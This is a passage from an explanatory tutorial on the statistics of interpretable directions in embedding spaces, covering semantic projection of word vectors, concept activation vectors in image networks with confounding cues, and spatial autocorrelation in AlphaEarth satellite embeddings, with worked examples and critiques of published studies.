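This example uses invented vectors and one seed word at each end. If "large" is (0.7, 0.1) and "small" is (−0.1, −0.5), then d = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. If "horse" is (0.5, 0.0), its position is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.0 × 0.6 = 0.40.

| Animal | Vector | Position | Size rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ant | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 |
| mouse | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.12 | 10 |
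| horse | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.40 | 70 |
| whale | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.68 | 100 |

The positions correlate with the ratings at 0.92. Five of the six pairs of animals are in the right order, and the ant and the mouse are reversed. Grand and colleagues reported both measures because a few extreme items can dominate a correlation but have little effect on the share of correctly ordered pairs.

*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) ranks 13 animals by size, using a direction built from seed words in real word vectors. The ranking wrongly places the ant third largest, behind only the mammoth and the whale.

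Both ends of the scale are necessary. When Grand and colleagues used words from only one end, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.06. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" removes what the two words have in common, such as being adjectives that describe objects.

### Results for 52 scales

Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates. They chose nine categories, including animals, cities, sports and first names, and 17 features, including size, danger and wealth. Most categories had 50 items, but animals had 34, weather had 37 and professions had 49. For each pairing of a category with a feature, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The study began with 56 pairings and dropped four, such as clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed.

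Across the remaining 52 pairings, the median correlation was 0.47, and the middle half ranged from 0.21 to 0.65. After correction for the false discovery rate, 32 pairings were significant on both the correlation and the ordering of pairs. The highest correlation was 0.94, for first names by gender. The table shows six of the features.

| Feature | Significant pairings | Range of correlations | Categories that failed |
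|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6 of 6 | 0.70 to 0.94 | None |
| Danger | 6 of 6 | 0.38 to 0.79 | None |
| Wealth | 5 of 5 | 0.37 to 0.53 | None |
| Intelligence | 3 of 6 | 0.08 to 0.65 | Animals, cities, states |
| Size | 2 of 4 | 0.14 to 0.70 | Cities, states |
| Cost | 0 of 3 | −0.16 to 0.02 | Cities, clothing, states |

A low correlation doesn't show that the vectors lack the information. For animals, the correlation with human ratings was 0.67 for size but only 0.07 for weight. Larger animals are generally heavier, so the size direction would probably have predicted the weight ratings much better than the weight direction did. The seed words for weight seem to have missed information that the vectors contain.

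Grand and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the items' names 10,000 times. The test was one-sided, which is appropriate because the seed words determine which end of the scale should have the higher ratings. Many correlations were higher than those from every shuffle, so they fitted a normal curve to the shuffled results to avoid p-values of zero. Adding 1 to both the number of shuffles that matched or exceeded the observed correlation and the total number of shuffles, as Phipson and Smyth recommend, would also have avoided them. To correct for multiple tests, they used a strict version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that allows for any dependence between tests. On the published figures, the ordinary version would have added two significant pairings, animals by speed and sports by arousal.

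### Confidence intervals for small sets of words

A correlation over 50 words can be clearly above zero and still be imprecise. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true correlation, using a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Correlations can't exceed 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided, and the usual calculation first applies Fisher's transformation:

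z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

For roughly normal data, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. For r = 0.5 and n = 50, the steps are:

1. z = ½ ln(1.5/0.5) = 0.549.
2. The standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146.
3. The interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or 0.263 to 0.835.
4. Converting back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives 0.26 to 0.68.

The direction could account for between 7% and 47% of the variance in the ratings. With 34 animals, the confidence interval for the correlation widens to between 0.19 and 0.72. Narrowing it to about 0.1 on either side would take around 220 items, more than most everyday categories contain.

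Detecting a difference between two correlations is harder still. If the correlation is 0.5 in one category of 50 items, it must be at least 0.74 in a separate category of 50 for the difference to be significant in a two-sided test. Many apparent differences between features in the study could be sampling noise.

Grand and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing items with replacement and recomputing the correlation. For states by wealth, the correlation is 0.52 and the bootstrap interval is 0.30 to 0.67, close to Fisher's 0.28 to 0.70. For cities by religiosity, the correlation is 0.46 and the bootstrap interval is 0.06 to 0.70, much wider than Fisher's 0.21 to 0.65. A few unusual cities probably produce much of that correlation. Consistent with this, only 58% of city pairs were ordered correctly, which was not significant.

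### The limit set by rater agreement

Even a perfect direction can't correlate at 1 with noisy ratings. Suppose the true rating of an item is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give. The average over 25 raters is this true rating plus some noise. If R is the reliability, the share of the variance in the averaged ratings that comes from true ratings, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R,

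so the highest attainable correlation is √R.

To estimate reliability, Grand and colleagues split the raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The median correlation was 0.94. Averages over all 25 raters are more reliable, and the standard adjustment for this gives R = 2 × 0.94/(1 + 0.94) = 0.97. The limit is then √0.97 = 0.98. With only one rater, R would be about 0.56, and even a perfect direction would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.75.

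Grand and colleagues divided each correlation by the split-half figure, which raised the median from 0.47 to 0.52. This overcorrects slightly. For a correlation of 0.47 and a split-half figure of 0.94, their method gives 0.50, while dividing by √R gives 0.48. Either way, rater noise explains very little of the gap between a typical correlation and 1. It explains somewhat more of the variation between pairings, since correlations were higher where raters agreed more (r = 0.39 across the 52 pairings).

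### What the choice of seed words adds

The researchers chose the seed words by intuition, and other reasonable words would have given different directions. Within a feature, the angle between one of the nine differences and the average of the other eight was typically about 57 degrees. Averaging makes the direction more stable, but the p-values and confidence intervals still take it as fixed, so they cover uncertainty about the items but not about the choice of seed words.

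One way to measure the extra uncertainty is to rebuild the direction from different seed sets and report the spread of correlations. If a scale has three seed words at each end, leaving out one from each end gives nine smaller sets, though synonyms from outside the original set would be a stronger test. Erk and Apidianaki describe a related check by Lucy and colleagues, who leave out each seed in turn and see whether it falls nearer its own end of a scale built from the rest. This check finds seeds that don't fit with the others, but a consistent set can still measure the wrong property.

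Choosing seeds after seeing the results is worse, because each seed set tried is another test to correct for.

As with single coordinates, directions chosen without regard to size can pass the shuffling test. Suppose that the size ratings of 50 animals exactly match the dimension on which their vectors differ most, that this dimension accounts for a fifth of the variance, and that the remaining variance is spread thinly over many other dimensions. About 31% of random directions would then pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Their correlations with size are real, so passing the test doesn't show that a scale's correlation comes from the words "small" and "large".

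A fairer comparison replaces the seed words instead of shuffling the items. The researcher draws random words for the two ends, builds a direction in the same way, correlates it with the unchanged ratings, and repeats this 999 times. The usual p-value formula applies, with random seed sets in place of shuffles. Random words are better than random numbers because differences between real words already tend to be largest along the dimensions on which the vocabulary varies most. Adjectives about as common as the original seeds are better still. The strictest comparison uses other meaningful scales, for example checking whether the danger direction predicts danger ratings better than the wealth and speed directions do.

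### Combining seeds with ratings

If the seeds give a poor direction, human ratings can help to correct it. Erk and Apidianaki looked for a direction f that fits the ratings of some words while staying close to the seed direction d, by minimising

J = α Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)² + (1 − α)(1 − cos(d, f)).

Here yᵢ is the rating of word i, and c and b put the ratings on the same scale as the projections. The first part penalises errors in predicting the ratings, the second penalises deviation from the seed direction, and α sets the balance between them. In their best model, they also added the seed words to the training data, with ratings more extreme than any real item's.

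When Erk and Apidianaki fitted a direction to the ratings alone, they got a perfect fit every time, even after scrambling the ratings, because they had 300 coordinates and only about 50 words. To measure performance on new words, they divided each category into five parts and, for each part, tested a direction fitted on the other four. They chose α and the other settings on six pairings that they left out of the results.

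| Vectors | Correct order, seeds only | Correct order, ratings only | Correct order, seeds and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 64% | 54% | 80% |
| BERT | 64% | 51% | 71% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 51% | 69% |

The combined method beat the seeds in all 50 pairings tested. It gained an average of 27 percentage points in the fifth of pairings where the seeds had done worst, and 2 points in the fifth where they had done best. It didn't help with word complexity or formality, which the seeds already measured well. With GloVe, the score fell from 74% to 72% for complexity and from 73% to 69% for formality.

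The gains are smaller than they look, because the score compares each test word with the training words as well as with other test words. A direction that reproduces the training ratings but puts every test word at the average carries no information about the test words. It would still get about 75% of comparisons with training words right, because a training word with a high rating usually does rate above the test word. With 40 training and 10 test words, it would score about 72% overall. The 80% for GloVe should therefore be compared with about 72%, not 50%.

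The prediction errors give a better idea of the improvement. The ratings were standardised, so predicting the average for every word gives a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's error with GloVe was 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 on new words. If the data are roughly normal, a method with that correlation puts 68 or 69% of pairs of new words in the right order, only a little better than the seeds' 64%. With BERT and RoBERTa the error was about 2, which is worse than predicting the average.

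### The same test on language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied semantic projection to the token embeddings of Gemma 3, the vectors the model looks up before its first layer. They built each scale's direction from ten pairs of opposites and compared the projections of 301 words with human ratings on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

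Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, then studied activations inside two Llama 3 models, using 360 words and 32 scales. For each word, they averaged the activations from four prompts, such as a request to define it. The correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to just above 0.8, and were slightly higher in the model with 3 billion parameters than in the one with 70 billion. Both studies used a survey of 1,750 Americans that collected about 24 ratings for each word on each scale.

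Using 360 words makes these results more precise. The confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 is 0.42 to 0.57, and even a correlation of 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It is less clear that each direction measures its own scale. People who rate a word as kind also tend to rate it as good and beautiful. In the Llama models, the first three principal components (the mixtures of scales that capture the most variance) accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions on all 32 scales. A direction that measured only good versus bad could therefore correlate well with many of the ratings. Comparing each direction's correlation with its own scale to its correlations with the other 31 would show how much of what it measures is specific to that scale.

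In the Gemma study, Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the embedding so that its dimensions had equal variance and were uncorrelated across the vocabulary, which stops a few dominant dimensions from affecting every direction. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They take this drop as evidence that the overlap between scales is part of their meaning. The size of the drop also suggests that most of the correlation doesn't depend on the dominant dimensions.

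Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the Llama models use these directions. They added a direction to a word's activations and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Shifting a word along one scale also changed the model's answers on other scales, roughly in proportion to how closely the two directions aligned. Shifting "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, would tend to shift the model's answers towards "soft" as well. Both the intended and unintended effects were about ten times smaller in the larger model.

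## Concept vectors in image networks and correlated cues

Researchers can find a direction for a concept in an image network from example pictures, much as a word scale gets its direction from a few opposite words. For "striped", they collect photos of striped things and some random photos, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the network's activations. But if most of the striped photos also show grass, the classifier may learn to detect grass.

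### From example images to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, or concept vectors. At a chosen layer, each image has a vector of activations z. A linear classifier learns weights v and an offset b so that v · z + b is positive for images with the concept and negative for the others. The weight vector v is the concept vector. It points from the images without the concept towards those with it, and projecting a new image's activations onto it gives one number, as with a word scale. A simpler version computes the vector without a classifier, by subtracting the average activations of the other images from those of the concept images.

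Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept affects the network's predictions, so their significance test uses a score based on slopes. For an image of a zebra, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(z) · v,

where h is the network's output for the class "zebra" and ∇h(z) is its gradient. S is positive if moving the activations slightly along v raises that output. The score is the share of zebra images with a positive S. A score near 1 means that the direction nearly always pushes towards "zebra", and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

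### The random-image test

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They then used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In their tests on zebras, the t-test removed a "dotted" vector that had scored high at one layer.

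Later implementations compare the concept vectors' scores with those of vectors that separate one random set from another. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version with 30 concept vectors and a threshold of p < 0.01. The random vectors' average score is usually very close to 0.5 because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector, which turns a score of 0.6, for example, into 0.4.

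Both versions can rule out that a result depends on which random images the researcher drew. But every run uses the same concept images, so any cue those images share is present in every run. Fifty photos taken with the same camera would probably also produce consistent scores, and their vector would then pass the test as meaningful. A stricter comparison would use other sets of images that each have something in common, just as the strictest test of a word scale uses other meaningful scales.

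The 500 runs also share the same concept images, so they aren't independent evidence about the concept. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 would be 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, yet a different set of striped photos might give 0.48. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their proof treats the concept images as fixed, so it doesn't cover the variation from choosing different ones. In Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, a concept has only about 50 examples on average.

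The scores can remain unstable even when the vector is stable. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, errors in the vector decide its sign arbitrarily, however small they are. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes/no count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half instead of 0 or 1. This makes the score more repeatable, but it does not correct a vector that detects grass instead of the intended concept.

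Sorting pictures along a vector can expose a shared cue. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes along a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photos. They also tested a cue they had planted, by training networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of which were wrong. They built separate vectors for the pictures and the captions, and the vectors' scores closely matched how well each network did on pictures without captions. The test worked because they knew the cue and could make examples of it alone.

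### Vectors built from false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a vector can detect a concept without having seen it. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without.
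2. Run it on further images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as containing it.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 images without the object.
4. Test both classifiers on the same held-out images, 100 with the object and 100 without.

The second classifier had no access to the object, yet its average accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a vector represents its intended concept.

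Not all of the 74% comes from backgrounds, however. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count a feature as spurious if it predicts the object but isn't necessary for it. The false positives for "car" were mostly roads and buildings, which are clearly cues. The false positives for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals, which dogs also have. A classifier that learned "animal" is using a real property of dogs, but that property isn't enough to tell a dog from a cat.

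They also found that an object's ordinary vector and its false-positive vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. They conclude that much of the ordinary vectors' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the two classifiers used the same 50 negative images. Suppose all three sets of images were random draws from one collection, and each vector was a difference of averages. Each average would differ from the collection's mean only by noise, with the same variance s. Each difference would have variance 2s, and the two differences would have covariance s because they subtract the same average, so their cosine similarity would be about s/(2s) = 0.5. The false positives also lie on the positive side of the ordinary vector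 by construction, which raises the similarity further. A fairer baseline would replace the false positives with 50 random images and keep the same negatives.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried removing the shared part from the ordinary vector:

v_new = v − (v · v_fp) v_fp,

where v_fp is the false-positive vector and both vectors have length 1. At a similarity of 0.62, this removes 0.62² = 38% of the vector's squared length. They then generated images that strongly activate each vector. For "car", vegetation and road were much less prominent after the removal. The same step would remove "animal" from the "dog" vector, so it can also delete part of the concept.

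### Three measures of alignment

Since accuracy can mislead, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measuring how well a vector matches its concept in three other ways. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they have replaced with random ones. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the classifier's output that comes from the part of the image where the object is. Augmentation robustness measures how little the vector responds to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image or replacing its background:

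robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖,

where Δz is the resulting change in the activations.

The table compares several ways of training the vector. "Outlines" means training it to predict where in the image the object is, using hand-drawn outlines. "Pooled" means adding up each channel's activations over all positions in the image before training, so that a feature counts equally wherever it appears.

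| Training method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary classifier is barely better than guessing. The outline method's accuracy drops much less, but it was lower to begin with. Some of the drop may come from the editing, because an object pasted onto a random photo looks unnatural. Pasting horses onto other pastures would show how large this effect is.

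The robustness scores should be compared with the score of a random direction. ResNet50 normally has about 100,000 activations at that layer, and a random direction among that many would score 0.997, because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change. The ordinary classifier's score of 0.938 for background replacement is high, but it means that the classifier's vector is about 25 times as sensitive to the background as a random direction would be.

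More training images helped the classifiers but not the differences of averages. If 99 of 100 horse photos contain grass, the one without it hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that photo. With 50 images of each kind, though, a classifier has so many weights that it fits all its training images perfectly for every object, so it can still rely on the grass despite a few exceptions.

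### How much correlation a probe can tolerate

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the strength of the correlation, in language models instead of image networks. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some kinds of sentence more often to set how strongly positive sentiment correlated with science. They trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

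They scored each method on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. A probe's score is the correlation between its output and the true label, averaged over the concepts. An autoencoder's score is the same average, using the feature that best matched each concept. A probe that had learned "science" instead of "positive" would score badly because "science" doesn't predict "positive" in these sentences.

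The probes' scores held steady up to a training-data correlation of 0.5 and declined beyond that. They remained the highest up to 0.9, where they began to fall sharply. A second experiment, which linked past tense to passive voice, gave much the same result. The correlations listed for the autoencoders skip from 0.5 to 0.9. If the probes were tested at the same settings, their decline could begin anywhere between those two values.

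Sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the differences between pairs of activations, kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1.0. They scored lower than the probes over most of the range, so they are more robust to correlation but not generally more accurate. At 1.0 the data contain no examples that separate the two concepts, and Mueller and colleagues note that no method can then recover the concepts without further assumptions.

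They suggest that with the best architecture, researchers may not need to worry about a correlated concept unless the correlation is nearly complete. This seems to conflict with the results on image networks, but those used far less data. If two yes/no labels each apply to half the items and correlate at r, they disagree on (1 − r)/2 of the items. At r = 0.9 that is 5%, or 5 of the 100 images used for one object in ResNet50. Even a tenth of the 382,459 generated sentences would contain about 1,900 such exceptions. With 1,900 exceptions, a probe can learn to ignore the correlated cue much more easily than with five.

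### Holding the cue fixed

Suppose a researcher has a "horse" vector and 200 held-out images, half of them with horses and half with grass.

| | Horse | No horse |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90 | 10 |
| No grass | 10 | 90 |

The grass and horse labels correlate at 0.8. Suppose also that an image's position along the vector correlates with grass at 0.9 and depends on horses only through grass. Its correlation with horses is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

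A correlation of 0.72 will be highly significant in an ordinary permutation test, since it is about ten standard deviations from the average shuffled correlation. As in the example of animals and size, the test can't remove the confounder, because images further along the vector really do contain more horses.

Partial correlation, which exposed size as the confounder in that example, removes the linear effect of the cue from both the position and the label. If x is the position along the vector, a the concept and c the cue, the formula is

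r(x, a given c) = [r(x,a) − r(x,c) × r(c,a)] / √{[1 − r(x,c)²] × [1 − r(c,a)²]}.

Here the partial correlation is (0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8) / √(0.19 × 0.36) = 0 / 0.26 = 0. The vector provides no information about horses beyond what the grass label provides.

A cue that correlates strongly with both the vector and the concept may explain only part of the association between them. With the same correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation between the vector and horses could be anything from 0.46 to 0.98. If it were 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.08/0.26 = 0.31, and the vector would contain some information about horses that the grass label doesn't.

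### When the cue is badly measured

The calculation removes only the cue that the researcher measured. Suppose the grass labels contain random errors, so their reliability R, the share of their variance that reflects real grass, is less than 1. The labels' correlations with the vector and with horses are then both multiplied by √R, while the correlation between the vector and horses stays at 0.72. The subtraction therefore removes too little, and some of the correlation due to grass remains.

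| Reliability of the cue | r, vector and measured cue | r, measured cue and concept | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The vector follows only grass in every row, but at a reliability of 0.8 it seems to contain a fair amount of information about horses. With 200 images, a partial correlation above 0.14 is significant, so even the one that remains at a reliability of 0.9 would be significant. Collecting more images with equally unreliable labels makes the false result more convincing. A researcher who knows the reliability, R, can correct for it by dividing the cue's two correlations by √R before using the formula, but an error in the estimate of R will still leave a nonzero partial correlation.

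Even without random mistakes, a yes/no grass label is a crude measure if the vector responds to how much grass there is. The linear adjustment also misses curved relations, and the influence of any unmeasured cue stays in the result. Adjusting for part of the concept itself has the opposite problem of removing too much. For example, holding "has four legs" fixed would remove much of what a horse vector is supposed to represent.

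### Balanced data, shuffling within groups and edited pairs

The next table compares partial correlation with three other ways of separating a concept from its cue. Vector A responds only to grass, and its correlation with grass is 0.9. Vector B has the same correlation with grass but also responds to horses, so its correlation with horses is 0.80.

| Method | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 0.72, significant | 0.80, significant |
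| Partial correlation | 0 | 0.31 |
| Correlation in balanced data | 0 | 0.26 |
| Shuffling within groups | 0.72, not significant | 0.80, significant |
| Effect of adding a horse to an image | 0 | 0.44 standard deviations |

Balanced data have equal numbers of images in all four combinations of horse and grass, so the two labels are uncorrelated. Training on such data can also improve the vector, because grass no longer helps the classifier. Partial correlation only evaluates a vector that already exists. The difficulty with balancing is finding enough images. Balancing the 200 images by discarding some would leave 10 of each kind, or 40 in all, and vector B's expected correlation of 0.26 would fall short of the 0.31 needed for significance. Collecting more photos of horses on beaches and in stables would avoid this.

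Shuffling within groups, as in the proposed test of occupation in the film ratings, keeps all 200 images. The images are grouped by whether they contain grass, so horses and grass still correlate at 0.8 in every shuffle. For both vectors, the shuffled correlations are centred on 0.72 instead of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Vector A's correlation of 0.72 is therefore typical of the shuffles, but vector B's 0.80 is about four standard deviations higher.

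This test doesn't assume a linear relationship with the cue, but vector A can still pass if the groups are too broad, like MovieLens's age bands. Finer groups soon contain too few images. Five yes/no cues make 32 groups of about six images each, and a group in which every image has a horse contributes nothing to the test.

Counterfactual pairs are two versions of an item that differ only in the concept or only in the cue. Editing a horse out of a photo while leaving the pasture shows whether the vector responds to horses. Replacing the pasture while leaving the horse, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did with their backgrounds, shows whether it responds to grass. For vector A, adding grass would shift an image by 1.8 standard deviations, while adding a horse would not shift it. To test the shift for significance, the researcher randomly swaps the two versions within each pair, as with pairs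 of sentences.

Using pairs of images that differ only in the concept doesn't require the researcher to name the cue in advance, as the other methods do, because subtracting one version from the other cancels everything they share. But the edit must change nothing else. Removing a horse may leave a blurred patch, and a vector that responds to blur would then appear to respond to horses. One check is to edit a patch of the same size elsewhere in the pasture and see whether the image moves along the vector by the same amount.

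## Satellite embeddings and environmental variables

A concept vector for horses can pick up the pasture behind the horse, and a dimension of a satellite embedding can similarly pick up location. Places near each other have similar climate, soil and vegetation, so a dimension that varies smoothly across a country can correlate with many environmental variables, including some it doesn't encode. This is easy to overlook because satellite datasets can have millions of points, which makes almost any correlation statistically significant.

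Google's AlphaEarth model turns a year of satellite images into 64 numbers, A00 to A63, for each 10-metre square of land. In *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, Rahman (2026) compiled a dictionary of what each number represents.

### A dictionary of 64 coordinates

Rahman collected embeddings at grid points about 2.75 km apart across the contiguous United States, for every year from 2017 to 2023. This gave about 1.73 million samples a year, or 12.1 million in all. Each sample also had 26 environmental variables, including rainfall, temperature, elevation, soil type, tree cover and population density.

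The table of correlations uses a random million of these samples. It contains the Spearman correlation of every coordinate with every variable, 64 × 26 = 1,664 in total. These are the six coordinates with the strongest results:

| Coordinate | Strongest correlations |
|---|---|
| A57 | Rainfall 0.78, leaf area 0.76, dew point 0.74, elevation −0.70 |
| A40 | Daytime surface temperature 0.78, soil organic carbon −0.78 |
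| A00 | Evaporation from soil and plants −0.74, rainfall −0.65, soil moisture −0.61 |
| A26 | Tree cover −0.74 |
| A48 | Two greenness indices 0.73 and 0.71, leaf area 0.72 |
| A50 | Average air temperature −0.70 |

Of the 64 coordinates, 34 have at least one correlation above 0.5 in size, and 62 have one above 0.3.

Rahman also trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict each variable from all 64 coordinates. On held-out samples, the forests explained more than 90% of the variance in 12 of the 26 variables. They explained 97% for average air temperature and 96% for elevation, but only 56% for population density and 30% for the direction a slope faces.

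The high figures for temperature and elevation partly result from how Google trained AlphaEarth. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026), the model was trained to reconstruct surface temperature, climate data and elevation from its embeddings, although the finished model computes the embeddings from optical and radar images alone. Several of Rahman's variables come from the same or closely related data.

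The evidence for individual dictionary entries is weaker. Rahman states in the abstract that the strongest relationships converge across the correlations, the random forests and a transformer trained to predict all the variables together. But no coordinate had the same main variable under all three methods. The correlations and the forests gave the same main variable for 11 of the 64 coordinates, including A57, A40, A26, A48 and A50. That is still more than the two or three matches expected if both methods had chosen at random from the 26 variables.

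### Significance in a million samples

Rahman reports p < 0.001 for every nonzero correlation in the table. With a million independent samples, a correlation of only 0.0033 reaches that level, although it explains about 0.001% of the variance. With all 12.1 million samples, a correlation of 0.0012 would pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,664 tests while explaining one part in 700,000 of the variance.

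In samples this large, the p-value is almost no help in judging whether a coordinate is a useful guide to a variable. The size of the correlation is much more informative. A57's correlation of 0.78 with rainfall accounts for about 61% of the variance in their ranks, while a correlation of 0.3, which nearly every coordinate reaches with at least one variable, accounts for 9%.

A large correlation isn't necessarily good evidence either. The calculations above treat every sample as independent, but the samples include seven years of data from each location and neighbouring locations less than 3 km apart.

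### Why unrelated maps correlate

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Suppose temperature in a circular country falls steadily from south to north, and an unrelated quantity also changes steadily in one direction. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the correlation between the two maps is cos θ. If the directions were chosen at random, two thirds of such pairs would have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. However many points the researcher sampled, they would provide exactly as much information about the correlation as three independent ones.

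Real maps are less regular, so it helps to measure how smooth they are. The semivariance at distance h is half the average squared difference between points that far apart:

γ(h) = average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 2, over pairs of points at distance h.

A plot of γ against h is a variogram. Semivariance is low for neighbouring points and usually rises with distance until it reaches the overall variance s². The correlation between points at distance h is then

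c(h) = 1 − γ(h)/s².

Benson and colleagues define the correlation length as the distance at which c(h) falls to 1/e, or about 0.37. They calculated it from 100,000 small patches of land around the world. The median was 1,240 km for AlphaEarth's raw coordinates, while the medians were between 200 and 270 km for the components that three standard methods, including principal component analysis, extract from the embedding.

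### Counting independent regions

The effective sample size can be calculated from the two maps' autocorrelations. If a coordinate x and a variable a both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average of the products xᵢaᵢ. For n independent points and unrelated maps, this average has a variance of 1/n. If each map is autocorrelated, the variance is instead

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cₓ(dᵢⱼ) cₐ(dᵢⱼ),

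where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and the sum includes each point paired with itself. The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ cₓ(dᵢⱼ) cₐ(dᵢⱼ).

If at least one of the two maps has no autocorrelation, the product of their autocorrelations is zero for every pair of different points. Only the n pairs of a point with itself contribute, so n_eff = n. When both maps are smooth, n_eff is smaller than n.

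When points densely cover a large area A, and each correlation falls off exponentially with lengths ℓₓ and ℓₐ, the formula simplifies to

n_eff ≈ A / (2πL²), with L = ℓₓℓₐ / (ℓₓ + ℓₐ).

The number of sampled points drops out. Halving the grid spacing would quadruple the dataset but leave n_eff unchanged.

The next table applies this to the contiguous United States, which covers about 8.1 million km². It is an illustration, not an estimate for Rahman's data. The 1,240 km length is the worldwide median for raw coordinates. The 200 km length is at the low end for the extracted components and represents a much less smooth map.

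| Length, coordinate | Length, variable | Effective sample size | Correlation needed, 1,664 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples independent | All samples independent | 12.1 million | 0.0012 |
| 200 km | 200 km | About 130 | 0.36 |
| 1,240 km | 200 km | About 43 | 0.59 |
| 1,240 km | 1,240 km | Fewer than 10 | Above 0.9 |

With 130 independent regions, the threshold is about 300 times as high as it is with 12.1 million independent samples. The last row accounts for the country's edges, because the short formula fails when the maps are smooth over distances comparable to the country's width. Lengths within the United States are probably shorter than 1,240 km, because a worldwide sample also includes differences between distant climates that one country doesn't contain.

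Rahman's strongest correlations would pass in the second and third rows. Twenty coordinates have a correlation of at least 0.59, including all six in the earlier table. With 43 independent regions and 26 unrelated variables, about three quarters of coordinates would have a correlation above 0.3 by chance, so finding 62 of 64 above that level is poor evidence. Only about one of the 64 would exceed 0.5 by chance, and 34 did.

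Even a coordinate that is clearly related to the environment may have the wrong dictionary entry. A57 correlates with rainfall at 0.78 and with leaf area at 0.76. With a million independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the rainfall correlation would be 0.779 to 0.781, but with 43 independent regions it is roughly 0.63 to 0.88. On that evidence, A57 could just as well be a leaf-area coordinate.

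The formula assumes that the similarity between two points depends only on the distance between them, not on their location or direction. This isn't true of a country with mountains on one side and plains in the middle. The formula also requires the correlation functions, which researchers have to estimate from the same data, and the estimates are worst at long distances, where there are few independent pairs. The thresholds assume that r behaves as it would for n_eff independent, roughly normal observations. The Bonferroni correction may be too strict, because many of the 1,664 tests overlap.

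Like neighbouring places, tokens from one document or proteins from one evolutionary family are not independent samples. A study of either should treat each document or family as a single unit when counting samples, shuffling data and holding out test data.

### Block cross-validation

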